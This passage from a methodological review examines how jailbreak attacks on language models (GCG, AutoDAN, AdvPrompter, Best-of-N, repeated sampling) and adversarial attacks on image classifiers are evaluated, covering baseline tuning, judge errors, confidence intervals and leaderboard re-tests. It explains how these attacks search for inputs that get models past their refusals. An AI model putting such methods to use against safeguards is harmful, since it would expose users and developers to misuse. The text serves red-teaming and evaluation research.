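The filter in nanoGCG, a widely used version of the attack, converts each suffix to text and back and rejects it if the tokens change. Beyer and colleagues found that this misses cases where the end of the suffix merges with the text after it. It also misses some control tokens, such as those marking the start of a turn, which ordinary users can't enter. As a result, attacks can be counted as successful when they would be impossible in a real chat, though in this test the stricter filter lowered success by only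 one point.

Storing the model's weights as 8-bit integers saves memory, but the rounding slightly changes the weights and therefore the losses. This matters because GCG picks the best of hundreds of candidates at each step. If two candidates have nearly equal losses, a small change can reverse their order and change which one the search continues from. The rounded model may also be easier or harder to jailbreak, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

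Beyer and colleagues say that 8-bit weights lowered success by 14%, but that figure compares 71% with the 85% for Hugging Face's template. With Meta's template in both runs, the drop is 6 points. It is also unclear which filter the 85% run used. Their table lists the strict filter, but their text describes the filter from the official GCG code. If the text is right, both the template and the filter changed in that run.

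With only 100 requests per run, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance, so the table is weak evidence that the filter or the 8-bit weights matter. Removing the system message made a much larger difference, lowering success by 30 points. The researchers include this result to show why evaluators should follow a developer's instructions about system messages. They don't explain the drop, and it is hard to predict whether removing a system message will raise or lower success. Liu and colleagues, for example, say that their attack did poorly on Llama 2 when the system prompt was "robust".

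### How the swings compare with reported gains

Many reported advances are smaller than the effect of the whitespace token. GCG's original lead over AutoPrompt on harmful requests to Llama 2 was 11 points, and BOSS beat a single long run by about 15 points on average. An error might not change the ranking of methods if it weakened them all equally, but an undetected error is more likely to weaken a baseline, because researchers usually know their own method best and are more likely to notice when it isn't working properly.

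The AutoDAN attack from Liu and colleagues, which uses a genetic algorithm to rewrite hand-made jailbreaks, shows how much a reported improvement can depend on the baseline. Their paper reports an average improvement of about 8% over GCG on three models, but by the refusal-phrase test AutoDAN leads by less than one point on two of them and by 15 points on Llama 2. Guo and colleagues later ran both attacks on Llama 2, and the table gives the success rates in percent.

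| Test of success | GCG, Liu's results | AutoDAN, Liu's results | GCG, Guo's results | AutoDAN, Guo's results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrases | 45 | 61 | 90 | 60 |
| Judged by a language model | 43 | 66 | 68 | 66 |

AutoDAN's results are almost the same in both papers, but GCG's success rate, measured by refusal phrases, is twice as high in one as in the other. As a result, AutoDAN's success rate is 15 points above GCG's in one paper and 30 points below it in the other. Guo and colleagues used only 50 requests, which may have been easier, but easier requests should have helped AutoDAN too. The difference more likely comes from how each team ran GCG.

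The stopping rule may also have affected the second set of results. Guo and colleagues stopped GCG as soon as an answer contained no refusal phrase, so it had no chance to improve answers that passed this test but were useless. On Mistral-7B, GCG's success rate was 100% when measured by the absence of refusal phrases and 42% when judged by GPT-4. The second figure might have been much higher if each run had continued until GPT-4 accepted the answer.

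AdvPrompter's results depend even more on the baseline. AdvPrompter is a language model that Paulus and colleagues trained to write readable suffixes. On new requests to Llama 2, its best version succeeded 12.5% of the time on the first attempt, compared with 1.0% for the shared GCG suffix. If GCG had reached the 84% in its original paper, AdvPrompter would have been more than 70 points behind, though its suffixes would still have been much easier to read and faster to produce.

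### Fixing the budget or the success rate

Poorly chosen settings can also make a baseline seem to need more computation than it does. Beyer and colleagues object that most papers report each attack at a single setting, usually the one with the highest success rate the researchers' computing resources allow. If one attack succeeds more often and the other uses less computation, such results don't show which is better. They recommend giving both attacks the same compute budget and comparing success rates, or choosing a success rate and comparing the computation needed to reach it.

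Consider an invented example in which attacks A and B use the same computation per step. The table shows their success rates in percent.

| Steps | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 40 | 55 | 65 | 72 | 75 |
| Attack B | 35 | 50 | 64 | 66 | 66 |

At 100 steps, attack A already succeeds slightly more often than attack B, and it reaches a 50% success rate sooner. But a paper that ran A for its default 500 steps and B for 100 could report that B achieves most of A's success with a fifth of the computation. That difference in computation would come entirely from running A for longer than necessary.

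According to Beyer and colleagues, researchers usually run GCG with its default settings, which use many steps, although it can reach substantial success rates with far fewer. In the whitespace experiment, GCG reached a 91% success rate in 250 steps, half the original number. Part of this success came from testing the suffix after every step, but those tests add little computation.

GCG still requires more computation than some other attacks. Beyer and colleagues count 256,000 forward passes for a default GCG run and up to 60,000 for PAIR, not including its judge. The ratio in FLOPs is probably much larger than four to one, because a model generating text can store its earlier calculations and process only one new token per pass, whereas each of GCG's passes usually covers at least the suffix and the target.

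Running times vary between papers as much as success rates do. Liu and colleagues report about 15 minutes per request for GCG on Llama 2 with an A100 graphics card. Guo and colleagues report 235 minutes on an older V100, although they ran at most half as many steps. The older card can't easily explain a 15-fold difference, because AutoDAN took only 1.7 times as long in the second paper as in the first. GCG therefore appears to take 1.3 times as long as AutoDAN in the first paper and 12 times as long in the second.

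When attacks are compared at a fixed budget, the winner can depend on the budget, as it did for the transfer attacks compared by running time. Comparing the computation needed to reach a fixed success rate doesn't work if one attack never reaches that rate. In the example above, B levels off at 66%, so we can't measure how much computation it needs to reach 70%. Plotting success rate against computation avoids both problems, and *Claudini*'s FLOP counts could be used for the horizontal axis.

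### Shared toolkits and shared errors

If every team used the same code, many of these differences would disappear. Two toolkits, HarmBench (2024) and AdversariaLLM (2025), standardize attack code and other parts of an evaluation. HarmBench also supplies 400 harmful requests and a language model to judge the answers. Tim Beyer, the first author of *Position*, also led the work on AdversariaLLM, so he has some interest in promoting shared toolkits.

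Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers still write their own code instead of using toolkits. In their experience, the toolkits are often inflexible, unreliable and hard to learn. Some try to handle many models through one simple interface, which can hide formatting problems that researchers need to see. Researchers also have little reason to build on a toolkit that its developers may abandon, and universities and journals give developers little credit for maintaining one.

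A shared toolkit can also spread an error to everyone who uses it or copies its code. Beyer and colleagues found that both nanoGCG and HarmBench often failed to exclude special tokens and other impossible inputs. For a separate comparison of ten attacks, the same team adapted HarmBench's versions whenever the original code was unavailable. Four of the image libraries had a similar problem, with PGD returning its last point instead of its best one.

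An error in a shared toolkit may not affect all attacks equally. If a toolkit left out Llama 2's whitespace token, it would weaken GCG and other attacks that aim for an exact sequence of tokens. It would have little effect on PAIR, which relies on a judge's verdict on the whole answer. Every paper that used the toolkit would then overstate PAIR's strength relative to GCG, and their agreement would make the error look like a well-replicated finding.

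Sharing a toolkit is worth this risk if other researchers check its code, because one correction can fix the problem for everyone. With separate code, each team has to find its own mistakes. The best way to check a toolkit is to run the original code for an attack on the same model and requests and investigate any large difference. Papers also need to state which version of a toolkit they used, because a correction or a changed default, like FastChat's, can make results from different versions impossible to compare.

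## Sampling noise and errors in judging success

Even when two attacks have equal budgets, equal tuning and correct code, one can look better by chance. It can also look better because the judge, usually a language model, wrongly labels some answers as successes or failures.

### How precise a success rate is

Researchers test an attack on a sample of prompts to estimate its success rate on all prompts of that kind. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true rate. For a success rate p on n independent prompts, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

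SE = √(p · (1 − p) / n)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction from the measured rate. If researchers repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

Beyer and colleagues give the example of an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 150), or 4.1 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. Most of the commonly used sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and some papers test as few as 40 or 50. With 25 successes in 50 prompts, the interval would run from 36% to 64%.

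Even these intervals can be too narrow, because the formula assumes the prompts are independent. Many prompts in AdvBench have nearly the same structure, so an attack that works on one is likely to work on others. On one reading-comprehension test, Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error. A single suffix optimized for many requests causes a similar problem. Researchers have to repeat the optimization, because one lucky run raises the success rate on all the requests, and testing the suffix on more requests doesn't remove that luck.

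### Testing a gain of eight points

Suppose an older attack succeeds on 50 of 100 prompts and a new one succeeds on 58 of 100. If the two attacks ran on different prompts, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.50 × 0.50 / 100 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 100) = 7.0 points

The 95% interval for the gain runs from −6 to +22 points. Two equally good attacks would differ by at least 8 points about a quarter of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the new attack is better.

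Researchers usually run both attacks on the same prompts, which allows a stronger, paired test. Some prompts are easy for any attack and others are hard, and an unpaired test counts this variation as noise. A paired test compares the attacks prompt by prompt, so prompts that both attacks break, or that neither breaks, cancel out. Miller gives the standard error of a paired difference as

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · r · SE_A · SE_B)

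Here r is the correlation between the two attacks' results across prompts. The more the attacks succeed on the same prompts, the smaller the error. This invented example shows two ways to get the same totals of 58 and 50.

| | Only the new attack succeeds | Only the old attack succeeds | Correlation | Standard error (points) | Chance of a split this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks mostly break the same prompts | 10 | 2 | 0.77 | 3.4 | 4% |
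| Attacks often break different prompts | 25 | 17 | 0.16 | 6.4 | 28% |

The last column assumes that the attacks are equally good, so each is equally likely to win on any prompt where they differ. A split of 10 to 2 is fairly good evidence for the new attack, while a split of 25 to 17 is not. Readers who see only the totals can't tell which split occurred, so papers should publish the result for each prompt.

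Miller also gives a formula for the number of prompts a test needs. An 80% chance of detecting a true 8-point gain at the usual 5% significance level requires about 140 prompts if the attacks overlap as much as in the top row, and about 510 with the overlap in the bottom row. If the attacks were run on different prompts, each would need about 600.

Comparing more than two attacks requires a further correction. Ten attacks make 45 pairs, so about two pairs would differ at the 5% level even if all ten attacks were equally good. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six language models on 1,497 questions and concluded that a ranking needs paired comparisons and a correction for how many are made. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of pairs. With 45 pairs, the split of 10 to 2 would no longer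 be significant.

### The best of ten settings

Chance also inflates results when researchers try several settings and report the best one. Suppose ten settings are equally good, with a true success rate of 50%, and researchers test each on its own 100 prompts. Each result has a standard error of 5 points and a 93.3% chance of falling below 57.5%. The chance that all ten fall below 57.5% is 0.933¹⁰, or 50%. In the other half of such experiments, the best setting looks at least 7.5 points better than it is.

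The average inflation is slightly larger. If φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability, the expected value of the largest of ten errors, in standard errors, is

∫ z · 10 · φ(z) · Φ(z)⁹ dz ≈ 1.54

Multiplying by 5 gives 7.7 points. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) uses the simpler formula √(2 ln N) to estimate how much a company gains by submitting N identical versions of a model to a leaderboard and keeping the best score. The formula is an approximation for large N, and for ten versions it gives 2.15 standard errors, about 40% too high.

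An attack tuned over ten settings would therefore appear 7.7 points better, on average, than an equally good baseline run once. Tuning both attacks over ten settings would inflate both scores by about the same amount, which is another reason to tune them equally.

Researchers usually test all the settings on the same prompts, which reduces the inflation. A sample with many easy prompts raises all ten success rates together, so it doesn't help one setting beat another. If the settings' results have a correlation of r, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 7.7 to 5.4 points.

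*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this kind of similarity for 66 ImageNet classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. That implies a correlation of about 0.6, which would reduce the inflation to 4.9 points. Settings of a single attack may be more alike than these classifiers, but GCG's random sampling could make them less alike.

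Researchers can remove the bias by choosing a setting on one set of prompts and reporting its success rate on a separate, held-out set, where luck on the first set gives it no advantage. The reported rate is still noisy, but it is no longer too high on average.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the selection effect on 14 language-model benchmarks by picking the top model on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring it again on the other half. The two scores differed by 2.4 points on average. For the full benchmarks, they estimated that the top score was between 0.1 and 3.9 points too high. The two largest estimates, 3.1 and 3.9 points, came from the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks, about as many as the smallest attack evaluations use. In their statistical model, halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

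### How a judge's errors create a lead

More prompts don't help if the judge makes systematic errors. Suppose an attack truly succeeds on a share α of prompts. The judge accepts a share TPR of the true successes (its true-positive rate) and a share FPR of the failures (its false-positive rate). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that the expected success rate is

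expected ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

In their example, attacks truly succeed 50% of the time on each of two models, and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's answers correctly. Yet the measured success rate is 46% for one model and 60% for the other. This happens if the judge counts 76% of true successes and 16% of failures as successes on the first model, but 90% and 30% on the second. Two attacks on the same model can produce a similar false gap, because an attack can change how the model writes its answers.

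Researchers who know both rates can correct the result. The formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) is equivalent to

true rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the reported 60%, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 50%, and the correction also turns the 46% into 50%. But it can widen the false gap if researchers use the same rates for both models. With the average rates of 83% and 23%, the corrected results are 38% and 62%, so the gap grows from 14 to 23 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this problem, which gets worse as the judge's two rates get closer together.

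Beyer and colleagues found a real case in which the choice of judge mattered. In 2024, Guan and colleagues compared how often OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet safely handled 313 harmful prompts. An automated judge rated o1 safe on 87.5% of them and Claude on 78.9%. If the models were equally safe, a gap that large would arise by chance 0.4% of the time. Human reviewers put the figures at 92% and 90%, a gap that would arise by chance 38% of the time.

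Judges can also miss successes. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) reports that every judge it tested with 7 to 9 billion parameters under-reported compliance, in one case by more than twentyfold. The judge in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that people identified, though it rarely counted a failed attack as a success.

### False successes from repeated tries

A small false-positive rate can have a large effect when an attack gets many tries and needs only one success. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed answers and its errors are independent. By the same formula as for restarts, the chance of at least one false success in 100 tries is

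1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An attack that never works would therefore have a success rate of 1% with one try per prompt and 63% with 100.

As with restarts, the formula overstates the effect if the errors cluster on certain prompts. If a judge with the same 1% average error rate made all its errors on one prompt in ten, it would produce false successes on only about 10% of prompts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that one judge's false positives varied by prompt. On the 20 hardest prompts, about 1.4% of the answers were apparent jailbreaks, and almost all of these were false. At that rate, 100 tries would give a false success on about 76% of these prompts if the errors on each prompt were independent.

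Extra tries also find more true successes, so a comparison is unfair if only one attack gets them. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a comparison in which Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies how a model samples its answers, succeeded on 89% of requests and GCG on 31%. Generation Exploitation had 392 answers per request, while GCG had one.

They also tested repeated sampling without any attack, drawing 50 answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat to each of 160 unaltered requests at a very high randomness setting. The judge accepted at least one answer for 83% of the requests. An earlier study with the same requests but a different judge reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. The 83% may include false successes too, because some of the requests were harmless and answers sampled at such high randomness can be incoherent.

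*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* provides some evidence that false positives don't explain most of the benefit of repeated sampling. Two people checked 400 answers that its judge had accepted. They found that 59% were harmful when the attack had produced only one answer, and 54% when the judge had accepted only one of many. Correcting for these errors lowered the BEAST attack's reported success rate on Llama 3.1 from 52% to 50% with 50 answers per prompt, and from 21% to 17% with one.

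Sampling kept most of its advantage after the correction because the judge had often accepted several answers to the same prompt, and these were unlikely to all be false positives. But the correction appears to treat the judge's errors as independent, so the corrected 50% may be too high. The one-answer result also doesn't match the stated method, since 59% of 21% is 12%, not 17%.

### Two judges and five million answers

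Beyer and colleagues ran ten attacks on 25 models and compared two common judges on 5,269,564 answers. The judges were HarmBench's 13-billion-parameter classifier and the 2-billion-parameter judge from StrongREJECT, another safety benchmark, which defines success more strictly.

StrongREJECT's judge gave consistently lower success rates. The gap varied widely, reaching 25 points for some attacks and 24 for some models, so the choice of judge could change the ranking of attacks. The researchers counted an attack as successful if any prompt it produced along the way worked, which gave each judge many chances to return a false positive. They had no human labels for these answers, so the comparison shows that the judges disagree but not which one is more accurate.

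### The human audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a March 2026 preprint, compares judges with human ratings. It covers five attacks on four models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. People rated 6,642 of the answers that StrongREJECT's judge had marked as harmful. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges agreed with the human ratings less than 60% of the time on average, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

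This result is narrower than the title suggests. The audit left out every answer that StrongREJECT's judge had marked as safe, including obvious refusals that most judges would classify correctly. The judges would probably be much more accurate on the full set of answers an attack produces. But false successes come from the harder answers, so poor accuracy on them can still greatly inflate success rates.

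The clearest example is Best-of-N (BoN), which makes small random changes to a request and succeeds if any version works. In this study, it made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, BoN had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest afterwards, so some of its apparent lead came from judge errors.

However, the correction may have understated BoN's success rate, because it multiplied that rate by the judge's precision, the share of accepted answers that people also considered harmful. Suppose precision is 20% and the judge accepts five answers to one request. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one answer is harmful is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, but the correction would give only 20%. The preprint recommends collecting several accepted answers per request for this reason.

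The error rate of StrongREJECT's judge is also unclear, because the preprint lists 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless answers as 22%, apparently with the percentages swapped. If the counts are right, the judge's precision was 22%, far below the 54% to 59% that *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks* found for the same judge. The two studies used different mixes of attacks and models, and their results suggest that researchers can't measure a judge's precision once and apply it everywhere.

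### When small, noisy tests are enough

Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small tests have advantages. Some attacks need hundreds of thousands of queries per prompt, so requiring larger tests would slow research and exclude teams with less computing power. Small samples can also be enough to detect large effects. GCG's 63-point lead over AutoPrompt at eliciting exact strings from Vicuna would be about eight standard errors even with only 50 prompts per attack. An unpaired test would need about 320 prompts per attack to have an 80% chance of detecting GCG's 11-point lead at getting Llama 2 to comply with harmful requests.

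They also note that machine learning has kept advancing despite flawed measurements. Image generators, for example, improved rapidly while researchers criticized the standard ways of scoring them. This is a good reason to expect researchers to recognize large advances eventually, but it is little evidence that any particular five-point gain is real. Having more teams repeat a comparison tends to average out random errors, but not a judge's bias if all the teams use the same judge.

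As a compromise, Beyer and colleagues suggest using a small, fixed set of prompts during development and the full set for a paper's main claims. They also recommend reporting results from more than one judge and checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack. Checking 100 answers would reveal a judge that is wrong half the time, but not a difference of a few percentage points between its error rates on two attacks.

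### Why image attacks are easier to score

Most of these problems don't arise with image classifiers, because a program can check exactly whether the predicted class is wrong and the perturbation is within the limit. If the model always gives the same answer for the same image, trying 1,000 altered images can't produce a false success.

The test sets are also much larger. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images and ImageNet has 50,000 validation images. At 50% accuracy, the standard errors are 0.5 and 0.2 points, compared with 5 points for 100 prompts.

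With 10,000 images, a paired test can detect very small gains. MultiTargeted's lead of 0.46 points over tuned PGD on CIFAR-10 amounts to 46 images. In an unpaired test, this lead would be indistinguishable from noise, because the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points. But if the attacks had different results on 200 images, MultiTargeted alone would have succeeded on 123 and PGD alone on 77. Two equally good attacks would produce a split this uneven well under 1% of the time.

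A precise result on one model doesn't show which attack is better in general. In AttackBench, PDPGD did better than APGD in ℓ1 on CIFAR-10 but worse on ImageNet. Testing more images from the same data sets would measure each difference more precisely, but only tests on more models and data sets could show which attack usually does better.

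## What re-tests of defended models show

The lowest robust accuracy anyone has measured for a defended model is the best estimate available, however much computation the attack took. Tests of defended models therefore don't need equal budgets, unlike comparisons of attacks.

### The worst case for each image

Let sₐ(i) be 1 if the model still classifies image i correctly under attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. For n images and any set of attacks,

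true robust accuracy ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ minₐ sₐ(i) ≤ minₐ (1/n) Σᵢ sₐ(i)

The last expression is the result of the best single attack. The middle expression takes the worst case for each image, so an image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. Here is an invented example with five images.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broken | Broken | Survives | Broken |
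| 2 | Broken | Survives | Survives | Broken |
| 3 | Broken | Survives | Broken | Broken |
| 4 | Survives | Broken | Survives | Broken |
| 5 | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Robust accuracy | 40% | 60% | 80% | 20% |

B is weaker than A, but it halves the combined figure because it breaks image 4, which A misses. C breaks only an image that A also breaks, so it adds nothing. Adding an attack cannot raise the combined figure, so including an overrated attack wastes computation but does no other harm.

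This reasoning assumes that every success is real. With a language model, each extra attack gives the judge more chances to wrongly count a harmless answer as a success, so the combined robust accuracy can fall below the true value.

### Defenses that hid their gradients

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) that many defenses looked robust only because researchers had tested them with weak attacks. They re-tested several defenses with SPSA, which estimates the gradient by comparing the loss at pairs of nearby points. SPSA never computes a gradient through the model, so it still works when a defense makes those gradients useless.

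*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reached the same conclusion in the same year by repairing the gradients instead. It examined nine defenses from the ICLR 2018 conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically unusable, and it used a different remedy for each problem.

Some defenses clean the image with a function g before passing it to the classifier f, and g has no useful derivative. The attack runs g as usual on the forward pass. On the backward pass, it pretends that g leaves the image unchanged, which is nearly true because cleaning alters the image only slightly. This gives

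∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

Leaving g out of the forward pass as well made the attack much weaker or useless. For defenses that randomly change the image, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws. For defenses with very long computations, it searches over a different variable whose gradient doesn't vanish or explode.

These attacks left six of the seven defenses with between 0% and 9% accuracy and the seventh with 55%. For three of the six, the figures are for the defense without the adversarial training that its inventors had combined it with. The next table compares robust accuracy, in percent, across the two studies. The ImageNet results are only roughly comparable because the studies limited the perturbations differently.

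| Defense | Earlier evaluation | Uesato and colleagues | *Obfuscated Gradients* |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | 75 | Under 10 | 9 |
| Random changes to the image, ImageNet | 36 | Under 1 | 0 |
| Non-differentiable image changes, ImageNet | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| High-level guided denoiser, ImageNet | 75 | 0 | – |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 47 | Under 47 | 47 |

Two teams using very different methods got almost the same result for PixelDefend, which is good evidence that the defense was weak. Neither team credited its result to a better optimizer. *Obfuscated Gradients* says the choice of optimizer matters far less than using an iterative attack at all, and Uesato and colleagues say much the same about gradient-free methods. The large drops in accuracy came from noticing that the gradients were unusable and working around them.

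The adversarially trained model lost far less accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, now lists its robust accuracy as 44.04%. Years of new attacks have therefore lowered its robust accuracy by about three points, while PixelDefend lost at least 65 points in a single re-test.

Researchers still find defenses that fail once an attack takes them into account. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defenses for AI agents that look at images of web-shop pages. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about the defense and 8.3% against an attack that took it into account. With a defense that adds random noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The test was small, but for each defense, the 95% confidence intervals under the two attacks don't overlap.

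### Tailored attacks and a standard suite

An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defense. After 2018, more researchers tried adaptive attacks on their own defenses, but often not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defenses, even though most of the inventors had tried adaptive attacks themselves. For each defense, they studied how it worked and designed a fairly simple attack against it.

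This takes expert time, and two experts may design different attacks. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced the same year, gives every model the same test. It runs four attacks in sequence and takes the worst case for each image:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss.
2. APGD with the DLR loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. FAB, aimed at the same nine classes.
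4. Square, a random search that uses no gradients.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten points. These drops show that the original tests were too weak, but not that APGD is ten points better than PGD. When they compared the attacks at equal iterations, PGD with the margin loss came within two points of APGD with DLR on average. Much of the drop probably came from better losses, longer runs and the variety of attacks.

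### A simple defense that caught up

Papers on defenses have the same problem with weak baselines as papers on attacks. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found that adversarial training overfits badly. As training continues, the model keeps getting more robust on its training images, but its robust accuracy on new images peaks and then falls. Stopping near the peak matched the gains from almost all the methods researchers had since proposed to improve adversarial training.

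The leaderboard's AutoAttack results for CIFAR-10 broadly agree. None of these models used extra training data.

| Training method | Network | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, original (2018) | WideResNet-34-10 | 44.04 |
| TRADES (2019) | WideResNet-34-10 | 53.08 |
| Adversarial training, stopped early (2020) | WideResNet-34-20 | 53.42 |
| Hypersphere embedding (2020) | WideResNet-34-20 | 53.74 |
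| Adversarial weight perturbation (2020) | WideResNet-34-10 | 56.17 |

TRADES adds a term to the loss that penalizes the model for changing its answer when the image changes slightly. It led the original model by 9 points, but plain adversarial training with early stopping matches it. The two weren't compared under equal conditions, because the early-stopped network is twice as wide and TRADES was attacked with a very slightly smaller perturbation limit. Some newer methods do improve on the early-stopped baseline. Adversarial weight perturbation (last row), which also makes small harmful changes to the weights during training, leads it by 2.75 points with the narrower network.

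### How far AutoAttack's figures still fall

RobustBench lists each model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest robust accuracy anyone has reported for it. The CIFAR-10 table for ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm has 98 defended models, the newest from 2024. The two figures are the same for 82 of them. The lowest reported figure is at most 0.13 points lower for another 11, and between 0.4 and 11.1 points lower for the other five.

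The 82 unchanged figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because many of those models may never have been tested with a stronger attack. One model allows a firmer check, because its developers proved that it correctly classifies at least 32.24% of the images under any allowed attack. AutoAttack measured 32.64%, so it overestimates the model's robustness by at most 0.4 points. But this small network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, so the gap could be larger for the leading models.

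Four entries on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards show how misleading AutoAttack can be for unusual designs. Each adds a component to another model on the leaderboard, so we can compare results with and without it. MeanSparse filters small variations out of the network's internal features, and the neural ODE adds a block that solves a differential equation. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

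| Added defense | Base model, best known | With defense, AutoAttack | With defense, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the top CIFAR-10 model | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse on another CIFAR-10 model | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| MeanSparse on the top CIFAR-100 model | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| Neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

All four additions make the model 1 to 5 points more robust when measured with AutoAttack, but less robust when measured with stronger attacks. The stronger attack on MeanSparse was APGD with an approximate gradient, the remedy from 2018. The stronger attack on the neural ODE ran APGD on the base model and transferred the resulting images to the defended one. Neither attack needed a new search algorithm, since APGD is already part of AutoAttack.

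### Are defenses fitted to the test?

Critics of standard suites often object that researchers will design defenses to pass them. The table above supports this objection, whether or not the designers had AutoAttack in mind. A researcher who tries many designs and keeps the one with the best AutoAttack score will tend to select a design that AutoAttack is weak against.

One of RobustBench's three safeguards is a restriction on which models may enter. A model's gradients can't be zero almost everywhere, and it can't use randomness or run an optimization loop when it classifies an image. Defenses that break these rules often only make gradient-based attacks harder. Another safeguard is that AutoAttack automatically flags some potentially unreliable results. It flagged the neural ODE and k-Winners-Take-All, which had the largest drop of the five, from 18.50% to 7.40%. It did not flag either of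 the MeanSparse models on CIFAR-10.

The third safeguard is to accept results from adaptive attacks and rank each model by its lowest known robust accuracy. This put the neural ODE in sixteenth place instead of fifth. It also creates an imbalance, because a model that nobody has tested with an adaptive attack keeps its AutoAttack score. The leaderboard's organizers say adaptive tests can't be standardized by definition, and they treat adaptive and standardized tests as complementary.

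For ordinary adversarially trained networks, the extra attacks reported so far have barely changed AutoAttack's result, so the suite seems a reasonable basis for ranking them. If a defense adds a component that could interfere with gradients, its AutoAttack result should count as provisional until someone has attacked that component directly.

### The same result at lower cost

A new attack can be useful even if it hardly changes what we know about any model. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, propose a better way to choose which wrong classes to target. AutoAttack picks the nine with the highest scores, but a class with a lower score can be easier to reach if its score rises quickly as the image changes. MALT estimates the distance to each class j as

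(z_y − z_j) / ‖∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓz_j‖

Here z_y and z_j are the scores for the correct class and class j. Suppose one wrong class is 2 points behind the correct class and closes the gap at a rate of 1 per unit of distance, while another is 3 points behind and closes it at a rate of 3. Their estimated distances are 2 and 1, so the second is the better target. AutoAttack failed on one ImageNet photograph, but MALT succeeded on it by targeting the class with the 52nd-highest score.

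MALT calculates this distance for 100 classes and runs APGD on the nearest nine. On nine leading models for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, robust accuracy was 0 to 0.07 percentage points lower under MALT than under AutoAttack. That is at most 7 more misclassified images out of 10,000, so the estimates of these models' robustness hardly change.

The claimed reduction in compute is much larger. MALT takes at most 1,900 forward and backward passes per image, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack. In timed runs, it was about five times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet and 3.5 times as fast on CIFAR-100.

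Most of this saving comes from leaving out three of AutoAttack's four attacks. AutoAttack's targeted APGD takes only 1,800 passes, slightly fewer than MALT. Measuring the benefit of the new targeting rule would require a matched comparison of these two attacks. Melamed and colleagues plot which targets led to successes under each rule, and MALT's nine targets produced more, but they don't give the resulting robust accuracy. The evidence supports using MALT as a faster test for these models, but it is weaker evidence of how much of the speed-up comes from choosing better targets.

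MALT also relies entirely on gradients, while AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square attack in case gradients are misleading. On k-Winners-Take-All, 30 restarts of Square helped produce the best known figure. An evaluator who used MALT for every defense would save time on ordinary models but risk missing the most important failures, those hidden by misleading gradients.

### When an inflated claim leads to a weaker test

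An exaggerated claim about an attack doesn't by itself make a robustness figure wrong. If an attack's reported five-point lead over APGD comes from a badly configured baseline, every adversarial example it found is still valid. But if evaluators believe the claim and replace a stronger test with the new attack, they will break fewer images and report models as more robust than they are.

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one CIFAR-10 model has 51.31% robust accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Relying on PGD alone would have overestimated the model's robust accuracy by nearly 9 percentage points.

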